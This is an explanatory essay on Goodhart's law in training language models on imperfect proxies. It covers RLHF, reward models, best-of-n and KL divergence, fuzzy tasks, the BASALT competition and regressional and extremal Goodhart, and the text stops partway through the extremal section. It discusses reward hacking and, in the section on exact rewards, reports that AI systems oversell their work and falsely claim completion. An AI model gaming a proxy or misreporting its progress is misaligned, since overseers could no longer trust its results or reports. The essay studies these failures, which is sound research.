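# Goodhart's law in tasks without an exact reward: experiments on optimising an imperfect proxy

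## Background: rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people chose it to track once somebody tries hard to raise it. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals and scientific publishing. It also applies to artificial intelligence, where developers train a language model by raising a score. For much of what they want from the model, such as a good summary or sound medical advice, nobody can write down an exact score, so developers use a proxy. If the law holds, raising the proxy score far enough will stop improving the model and may make it worse.

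### Training a language model on scores

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call the model in this role a *policy*. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats many thousands of times with new prompts. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the model a correct answer. But this also causes problems, because apart from the prompts, the reward is the only information the model gets about what its developers want.

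The simplest scorer is a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with the known one, and for a coding task, it runs a set of tests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the main training methods, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that such a program can't be exploited. A program that checks only the final result gives the same reward to a lucky guess with invented working as to a valid derivation.

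No program can check whether a summary is good, so for tasks like that developers often train a *reward model*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second language model, altered to output a single number instead of text, then learns to predict their picks. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

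$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are predicted to be equally likely to win a comparison, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning. Adding five points to every score does not change these predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero. Training a policy against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

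A third option replaces the human annotators with a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares the answers. This is much cheaper at scale, but it trains the policy towards one model's approximation of what people value. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward inherits that model's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

### The true objective and the proxy

The *true objective* is what the developers or users want from a task, whether or not anyone can state it. The *proxy* is the measure that training raises instead. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, Wang and colleagues write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. They count a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. An *exact reward signal* is a score that ranks every possible outcome in the same order as the true objective.

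Some tasks have an exact signal. If the task is to split a number into two factors, a program can check the answer by multiplying them. Such signals are rarer than the word "verifiable" suggests. A programmer wants code that works on every input, but a test suite checks only some of them. For a summary or a piece of advice, all three scorers are proxies, and arguably so are the annotators, since a reader in a hurry may pick the summary that sounds more confident. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short exposition of the mathematics used below, notes that human preferences can also miss what people care about, but sets the problem aside.

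An imperfect proxy can still be very useful. Training on a reward model that agrees with annotators on most ordinary pairs of answers will usually improve a policy for a while. But that agreement only shows how the reward model performs on ordinary answers, and training moves the policy away from these towards whichever answers score highest. How well the proxy works therefore depends on how strongly answers are selected for their proxy score, and experiments need a way to measure that strength.

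### Measuring optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is the strength with which outputs are selected or trained for a high proxy score. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n* sampling, which requires no training. The policy generates $n$ answers to the same prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising $n$ raises the pressure. The method is crude but performs well compared with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites.

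Best-of-n also takes little compute to study, because one large batch of answers can be reused for every $n$ up to the batch size. The experimenter ranks the answers by proxy score and calculates how likely each one is to rank highest in a random subset of size $n$. The average of the answers' true scores, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the expected true score of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues used this method to estimate scores over a whole range of $n$.

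To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis, researchers usually report the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. To compute it, we draw answers from the new policy, divide each answer's new probability by its old one, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, in nats, is zero if the policy has not changed and one if every answer the new policy gives is about 2.7 times as likely as before.

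For best-of-n there is no need to estimate anything, because the divergence has an exact formula, which Gao and colleagues take from earlier work on summarisation:

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive the formula by placing every possible answer on a scale $u$ from 0 (worst proxy score) to 1 (best), so that a single draw from the starting policy is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ draws lands at $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so an answer there becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as under the starting policy. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the selected answers, which equals $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

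For $n = 100$, the natural logarithm is 4.605, and subtracting 99/100 leaves about 3.6 nats. A policy that always answered from the top 1% of the scale would reach 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 reaches less because a hundred draws include at least one answer from the top 1% only about 63% of the time.

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers drawn, so applying more optimisation pressure takes many more draws. Four draws per prompt give 0.6 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling in practice, because each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

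The formula assumes that answers never tie. If a policy gives the same answer every time, choosing the best of a hundred answers changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, yet the formula still gives 3.6. The error is probably small for summaries and essays, because long answers rarely repeat word for word, but it may not be small for one-word answers.

KL divergence has a second use, as a brake. In the standard form of RLHF, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting one:

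$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price per nat.

A nat of KL divergence does not have the same effect in every method, so comparisons between experiments on this axis need care. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to reach the point where optimisation does damage. Part of the reason is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score. A policy that drifted into British spelling, for example, would gain divergence and, most likely, no reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a good deal while adding very few nats. Gao and colleagues advise using KL to compare runs of the same method, but not to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted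 against the proxy score instead.

### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser to the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." These regularities linked monetary quantities to the wider economy. If a government tried to use one of them to control the economy, the link would weaken, because financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset (McIntyre, 2000) and money moves into those the official measure leaves out.

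The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in her 1997 article on audit in British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, gives the page as 308. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, an author on accountability, who had put the idea in general form a year earlier, writing that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both credited the law to Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law, a similar statement about social statistics, arguably came first.

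Strathern's wording widened Goodhart's law from observed correlations that a regulator relies on to any measure used as a target, including the reward in a training run.

### A weak reading and a strong one

Both sentences state only that the measure gets worse. Many people who cite the law mean that optimising the measure also damages the thing it was supposed to measure, which is a separate claim and needs different evidence.

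Teaching to a test shows the difference between the weak and strong readings. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items that were going to appear on the final test. After that, a high score was no longer good evidence that a child could read, which is the loss of information that the weak reading describes. If the children also learned less than they would have in ordinary lessons, because drilling took up hours that could have gone to reading, that would confirm the strong reading. The test scores can't show whether this happened, because they would have gone up either way.

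El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise the distinction. Under their weak law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and under their strong law it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the discrepancy between goal and measure, particularly on how often it takes extreme values. Their weak law is the limiting case of the everyday version, where the proxy has no information left and further selection achieves nothing. A proxy that has lost only some of its information can still guide improvement.

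*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the law by how the average true value of the selected outcomes changes as selection by proxy score gets stricter. Let $G$ be the true objective, $M$ the proxy, and $m$ the threshold that a proxy score must exceed. The average is then $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, tracked as $m$ rises. Suppose careful editors grade a large pile of summaries out of ten, and the top tenth by proxy score averages 7. If the top hundredth and the top thousandth both average 7.4, stricter selection has stopped helping, which is the weak case. If the top thousandth instead averages 6, stricter selection is lowering the true value, which is the strong case. The paper also allows for a case in which the goal and the proxy stay correlated however high the threshold goes, and there the law does not apply.

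Papers differ on how far the true objective must fall before the effect counts as strong Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* formally defines it as the objective's average falling to the lowest value the objective can take. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses a milder condition, in which the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scorers and the expected goal declines with further optimisation. Most experiments use the milder sense. Gao and colleagues use *overoptimisation* for the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the true objective. A policy at that stage is worse than it was at its peak but may still be better than it was before training. A report that performance "fell" therefore doesn't specify whether it fell only below its peak or also below its starting level.

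With models of the GPT-3 generation, ordinary training could apply enough optimisation pressure to make the true objective decline. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically run reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of around 10 nats from the initial model before this decline began. The proxy keeps rising after the true objective peaks, so finding the peak requires a second measurement that is closer to the true objective and is not used in training.

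## Tasks whose objective cannot be written down, and how to find them

A developer with an exact reward signal needs no second measurement, because an outcome with a higher score is always a better outcome. Goodhart's law can cause harm only where an outcome can score higher without being better. Studying it therefore requires tasks that lack an exact signal, and tasks can lack one for several unrelated reasons.

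### What an exact signal requires

An exact signal must be correct for every possible outcome, including those that nobody has seen yet. A score that ranks a million ordinary answers correctly but overrates one strange answer is not exact.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank many solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that fits eleven unit hexagons has all five. The speed of a check and the number that can run at once affect only whether training on the score is practical. The other three affect whether the score is exact, and many tasks lack at least one of them.

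People can often recognise success at a task without being able to state a rule that defines it. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of summarising an article. A good summary includes the details that matter most, but which details those are depends on the context, and nobody knows how to formalise that dependence.

On other tasks competent judges disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates disagreement that more information would settle from disagreement that it would not. The paper calls a task fully verifiable if the input $X$ determines the correct output $Y$, which is written $H(Y \mid X) = 0$ in information theory. Translating the English word "you" into French is not fully verifiable, because the choice between *tu* and *vous* depends on how well the speakers know each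 other. Two translators may disagree until they learn this, and the paper calls such tasks ideally verifiable. Two readers of a poem may go on disagreeing however much they know, and the paper calls tasks like that unverifiable. Even a fully verifiable task may have no practical check, since the input can determine an answer that no computer could work out in a reasonable time.

Some tasks have a clear answer that arrives too late to train on. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for the general population.

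People can also be unable to observe the outcome when the objective is their own. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. He gave the example of smartphones, since buyers can tell which phone they prefer far more easily than they could build one. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, a blog post, uses a refrigerator to argue nearly the opposite. Its author could not tell which fridge is best by the author's own long-term values. Even a purported proof would not help, because the author doesn't understand those values well enough to check the proof's assumptions about them. The two claims are compatible, because a buyer's preference in the shop is easy to observe but is only a proxy for how well the phone will serve the buyer over the years.

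### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and poor judges

Researchers now call many of these tasks "fuzzy". Shah and colleagues wrote of fuzzy tasks in 2021, and Leike published "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

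A task is crisp to the extent that people can settle what counts as success, but a particular score used as the reward for it may still be inexact. Bowkis and colleagues count writing code for an experiment as crisp, yet a developer who wants to train a model to write such code may have only a test suite to score it with.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also distinguish fuzzy tasks by how hard they are to supervise, which matters more for Goodhart's law. Some are easy to supervise because people judge the output reliably, even though they can't explain how. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

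Systematic errors are much harder to deal with than random ones. Suppose each judge picks the worse of two summaries 30% of the time, independently of the other judges. A majority vote of fifteen judges then picks the worse summary only about 5% of the time. But suppose the worse summary has a confident tone that persuades 70% of judges to pick it. The same vote then picks the worse summary about 95% of the time, and adding judges raises that rate. Training on these judges' verdicts would teach a policy to sound confident.

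Experts can share an error for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Scientists usually correct such mistakes because later experiments expose them, though Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

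This kind of correction only works if somebody can safely observe the outcome. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a failure could kill a patient. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Griffin calls tasks *unsafe to verify* when the direct test could be catastrophic. The main example is research on aligning a superintelligent AI, where the full test would be to deploy the system and see what it does.

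Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback may be one component of fuzziness, but it seems better to treat the two separately. The criterion of success can be clear even when a test is unsafe, because nobody would disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened. Better judges would also not make the test any safer to run.

### Four borderline cases

Spotting a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task because nobody can write down what makes a patch of pixels a bus, and people may disagree about a minibus or a bus half-hidden behind a van. Bowkis and colleagues still class it as easy to supervise, and people's labels probably come close to an exact signal. The system can answer only yes or no, so optimisation has little room to find an answer that misleads the labeller. If the task were to draw a bus, people would have to rank millions of possible pictures, and their judgement would be much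 easier to exploit.

A chess spectator may have no idea why a grandmaster's move is good but can see who won, and Leike points out that reinforcement learning needs only the result. The result is an exact signal as long as the objective is to win and the program allows only legal moves. If the objective is to give a beginner an enjoyable game, the result is a rather poor proxy.

A test suite is harder to classify. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes checks that test only necessary conditions for correctness. If the tests are sound, a program that fails is wrong, but a program that passes may be wrong too. Such a suite never ranks a correct program below an incorrect one, but it gives the same score to a correct program and an incorrect one that passes every test. Training on this score does not favour the correct program, and the incorrect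 one may well be easier to write.

Griffin observes that it is hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but that an idea for making AI systems more capable will eventually either improve their benchmark results or fail to. An experimenter could therefore collect reviewers' verdicts now and compare them with the results later. For an idea about aligning superintelligence, there may be no result that is safe to wait for.

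### Whether any reward is exact

Almost any reward has a fault if one looks hard enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, covers GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Even there, the checker may fail to extract a correct answer or may score an answer that the length limit cut short. If no reward is ever exact, saying that a particular task lacks an exact reward does not distinguish it from any other task.

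This objection is right about the strict definition, at least for most of the rewards that developers use. But the gap between score and objective is much larger on some tasks than on others, and developers need to know how large it is before they train on a score. *What Broke & Why* rates the gap as small for exact-match mathematics and for locating objects in images, and as large for search behaviour and badly designed web tasks. A program can check all of these, but the guide warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable". It treats the ratings, which are rough labels rather than measurements, as forecasts of how likely a policy is to exploit the reward.

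Current models also seem to behave worse on tasks that are harder to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on its author's experience, reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. It reports this behaviour mostly on larger and more difficult tasks and on those that a program can't easily check.

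A single scale from exact to inexact leaves a lot out. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 blog post, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that are merely expensive to verify deserve their own category, because AI will probably automate them much sooner than the rest. A task's position on the scale can also depend on the model that attempts it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable.

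For Goodhart's law, it matters which answers a check gets wrong as well as how many. A check that wrongly passes one ordinary answer in a thousand may be worse to train on than one that makes ten times as many errors at random, if the policy can learn to produce the wrongly passed answer every time. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the harm depends on how often the discrepancy between goal and measure takes extreme values.

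### Why ordinary game benchmarks are unsuitable

Shah and colleagues note that researchers typically test methods for learning from human feedback on video games that have a score. The researchers hide the score from the agent, train it on human feedback instead, and then use the score to check whether it has learned what they wanted. Shah and colleagues rejected this approach because the game alone may reveal the goal.

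In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't take the actions that lead to winning gets stuck or dies, and death ends the episode. Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Burda and colleagues of agents driven by curiosity alone, rewarded for reaching situations they can't yet predict. Such an agent has to stay alive to see anything new, and in these games staying alive usually earns points. The agents tended to score well without ever receiving the game's own reward.

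The other example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose standard task is to hop forward. Kostrikov and colleagues, also in 2018, trained it with a constant reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at every step. A constant reward contains no information about the goal, but an episode ends when the robot falls, so the robot maximises its total reward by staying upright. On the task's true score it reached 1,000, about a third of what an expert achieves.

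A method that learns nothing from people can therefore look moderately successful on these benchmarks. These benchmarks would also mislead a study of Goodhart's law, because a badly flawed proxy may seem harmless if the environment pushes every agent towards the intended behaviour.

### The BASALT competition

Shah and colleagues' alternative was the MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT, a competition first held in 2021. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. People pursue many different goals in Minecraft, so surviving in it reveals little about which goal the organisers have in mind. The competition had four tasks, and competitors received each one as a short description in English, with no reward function:

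- *FindCave*: starting on a plain, explore the area and find a naturally formed cave.
- *MakeWaterfall*: starting in the hills with buckets of water, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- *CreateVillageAnimalPen*: build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- *BuildVillageHouse*: build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

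Each description leaves much to judgement. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a report on the second competition, includes the full instructions for 2022. These forbid digging down from the surface to reach a cave, presumably because an agent could then end up in a cave without having looked for one. For the house, the organisers said they preferred slight deviations from the existing houses to an exact copy, as long as the style stayed the same. It is hard to imagine a program that could check this.

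Competitors could use any method that did not extract hidden information from the game's software. This ruled out reading the state of the world from the simulator, an easy way to write a reward that developers of real systems don't have either. The organisers also supplied recordings of people doing the tasks.

To score the agents, the organisers ran them in test worlds and recorded videos. A human judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and picked the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill then turned these verdicts into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every comparison. To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled the scores on each task:

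$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $x$ is an agent's TrueSkill score on the task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores. The lower limit of 1 in the denominator avoids magnifying tiny differences when all the agents behave alike. An agent's overall result is the average over the four tasks.

#### The 2021 round

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that about 300 people registered and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. A reasonably stable ranking required thousands of comparisons. The top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth only 0.05. Each of the top three did best on a different task, which suggests that the tasks call for different abilities. No team made much progress on the house-building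 task.

The winning team, KAIROS, trained a classifier on about 82,000 hand-labelled images and combined it with behaviour that its members had programmed. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on pairs of video clips. Its members lacked time to judge the pairs themselves, so they used a rule that ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left that agent out of its entry. The team thought this happened because the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. High accuracy on its own comparisons therefore does not guarantee that a reward model is useful for training.

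Human judgement was also noisy. Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might well have put the top three in a different order. The public leaderboard during the competition was based on fewer comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from it. Competitors therefore had little way of knowing whether a change to their agent had helped.

#### The 2022 round

The second round attracted 446 people and 504 submissions, compared with 358 people and 271 submissions in the first, by the organisers' later count. Competitors could now start from OpenAI's VPT, a model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos and could already navigate the game. The organisers recruited 65 judges through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and required them to justify every verdict. After removing 417 poor answers, they had 3,049 comparisons. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of these, depending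 on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. The change of judges may account for some of the difference.

The organisers also had two skilled humans and an agent that acted at random compete under the same conditions. The baseline in the table is the simple imitation agent they gave to competitors.

| Agent | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
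| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The judges clearly told good play from bad, since both humans scored far above every agent on every task and the random agent came last. The scores can't show whether agents improved between the two rounds, because a TrueSkill score is meaningful only relative to the agents in the same set of comparisons.

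The competition's ranking was an imperfect proxy for its organisers' goal of encouraging methods that learn from human feedback. GoUp won largely by dividing each task into parts and writing scripts for whatever its members knew how to program, including fixed routines for building walls and doors. KAIROS returned with a method that learned from human preferences and averaged −0.36, slightly below the baseline. Milani and colleagues discuss this mismatch, which they had tried to reduce by offering separate prizes for research, one of which went to KAIROS.

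#### The BEDD dataset

The organisers then released their data. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, in 13,928 videos, and the 3,049 comparisons from 2022. For each comparison, the judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human or chose the better place for the waterfall.

GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but the judges rated it worse on everything else they considered, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A program that checked only for a waterfall would have rated the agent almost as highly as a person.

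BEDD also contains a few ready-made proxies. Milani and colleagues counted right mouse clicks as a stand-in for the number of blocks placed. In the recordings, people clicked around 180 times when building a house and between 20 and 40 times for the waterfall and the pen. The count is useful for monitoring, because an agent that never clicks has not built a house. They warn against training on it, since an agent can easily exploit it, for instance by placing blocks at random.

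Nobody in the competition ran that experiment. BASALT supplied the tasks and the human judgement but no common proxy, and the organisers did not vary optimisation pressure. They also treated the judges' verdicts as the objective. Shah and colleagues were not very worried about biased judges, because competitors were supposed to aim at whatever the judges preferred. They added that in real applications somebody would have to check that the ratings match real-world value. Researchers can therefore use BASALT to study how a proxy departs from human judgement, but not how human judgement departs from the true objective.

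The other limit is human time. The 3,049 comparisons took people 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. Measuring ten levels of optimisation pressure with 300 comparisons at each would take about as long.

### Collecting fuzzy work from real projects

Minecraft is far from the work people want AI systems to do, and benchmarks closer to that work tend to leave out its fuzzy parts. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 essay, makes this criticism of HCAST, a set of tasks that researchers use to estimate how long a piece of work AI systems can complete. The essay calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to check whether anyone has achieved it. It argues that long software projects contain a lot of fuzzy work, which benchmarks leave out because it takes too much effort to grade. Models also do better when they can check their own progress, so a benchmark made of gradable tasks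 will tend to overestimate what they can do on real projects.

The reasoning is plausible, but the essay's only direct evidence is the informal observation that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

It proposes collecting tasks from engineers as they work. Before starting a task, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what they intend to do. After finishing, the engineer saves the result. A language model then expands the rough note into instructions that another AI system could follow, and drafts conditions a judge model could use to grade the outcome. The engineer checks these conditions, an AI agent attempts the task from the saved starting point, and either the judge model or the engineer grades the attempt.

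Grading is quick because the engineer has just done the same work and only has to judge whether the agent's version would have been an acceptable substitute. According to the essay, this should take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task, so twenty gradings would take about as long as creating it. The essay acknowledges that the method will miss the fuzziest work, such as writing a strategy document or doing exploratory research, whose results neither a judge model nor a person can easily grade.

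This scheme could be useful for experiments on Goodhart's law, because each task comes with a judge model's conditions and a well-informed human's verdict, which could serve as the proxy and the reference standard respectively. One weakness is that the conditions come from an existing solution, so they may penalise a good solution of a different kind.

Grading with a language model does not remove the difficulty. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether models can follow complex instructions. They found that results changed with the phrasing of the instructions, the metrics were not comparable, and the judge models made the scores unstable.

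### Choosing a task for an experiment

In the 2023 talk, Leike said that a task for research on supervising AI should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have a right answer that the experimenter has some way of knowing. These requirements conflict, because a real task that people can't evaluate usually has no answer key.

Leike's method gives an experimenter who cannot grade responses in general a known answer to check evaluators against. The experimenter takes a real question and response, and makes a second version of the response with a subtle flaw added. Each evaluator sees only one version and has to find out whether it contains the flaw. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. In an earlier experiment with summaries,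 Leike and colleagues found that people spotted more flaws when they could read critiques written by a language model. The flaws that people planted in that experiment may have been easier to find than those that models produce by themselves.

Overoptimisation adds requirements of its own, because an experiment has to follow the same task from weak optimisation pressure to strong. A good task for this purpose meets the following criteria:

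- People want the task done, or it closely resembles something they want done.
- No available program captures the objective, but informed judges agree often enough to rank good work above bad.
- The environment doesn't give the goal away. An agent trained on a constant reward, or on none, should score badly.
- The starting policy does the task passably, so that its results can get better or worse. In 2021 the village house failed this test, since almost all the agents did equally badly.
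- The experimenter has a reference standard that is closer to the objective than the proxy is, and can afford to apply it at many levels of optimisation pressure.
- The outcome arrives soon enough to measure, and a bad outcome harms nobody.

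## How optimising a proxy goes wrong

When a reference standard falls during an experiment, the fall alone is not enough to identify the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four mechanisms that can produce one: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often act together but differ in how much damage they can do.

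One example illustrates all four. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer the public's questions well. In a sample of graded answers, longer ones tend to have higher grades, since a thorough answer takes more words than a cursory one. Length is easy to measure, so the developer uses it as the proxy.

### Regressional Goodhart

An answer can be long because it is thorough or because it is wordy. The longest answer in a batch is probably a bit of both, so it will usually be less good than its length suggests. This is called regressional Goodhart, which happens because selecting for an imperfect proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

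We can calculate how much of a high score is error. Write $X$ for an answer's true value, $Z$ for the error and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ for the proxy score, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both have normal distributions. The expected value of $X$ given $\hat{X}$ is then a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of $X$ and $\hat{X}$ divided by the variance of $\hat{X}$. Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just $\text{Var}(X)$, and the variance of the sum is $\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)$. This gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

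$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If an answer's proxy score is above average by some amount, its true value should be above average by only a fraction of that amount. Gao and colleagues show that this relationship also holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed but stays within a narrow range.

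Let the true value and the error both be standard normal, so that the fraction is one half, and let the developer pick the best of 100 answers by proxy score. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's proxy score averages $2.51 \times 1.41$, or about 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is true value and the rest is luck. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives:

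| Answers drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value if the developer could select on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The true value falls further behind the proxy in every row, but it keeps rising. A noisier proxy only makes it rise more slowly. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 100 scores about 7.9 on the proxy and still gains about 0.8 in true value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable for any inexact measure. On its own, it only makes the gain in true value smaller than the proxy score suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, the true reward would have to rise whenever the proxy reward did. In their experiments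 the true reward eventually fell, so either the noise did not meet the formula's assumptions or another mechanism was acting.

Error that is independent of quality can also do only limited damage, whatever its distribution. A good answer needs less error in its favour than a bad one to pass a given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. The answers that pass are therefore, on average, at least as good as answers picked at random. If selecting by proxy score gives worse results than random choice, the error must depend on quality in some way.

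### Extremal Goodhart

Suppose the graded answers had between 100 and 500 words. Optimising for length soon produces answers of several thousand words, and the sample doesn't show how a grader would judge them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Extreme values of the proxy may occur only in circumstances very different from those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

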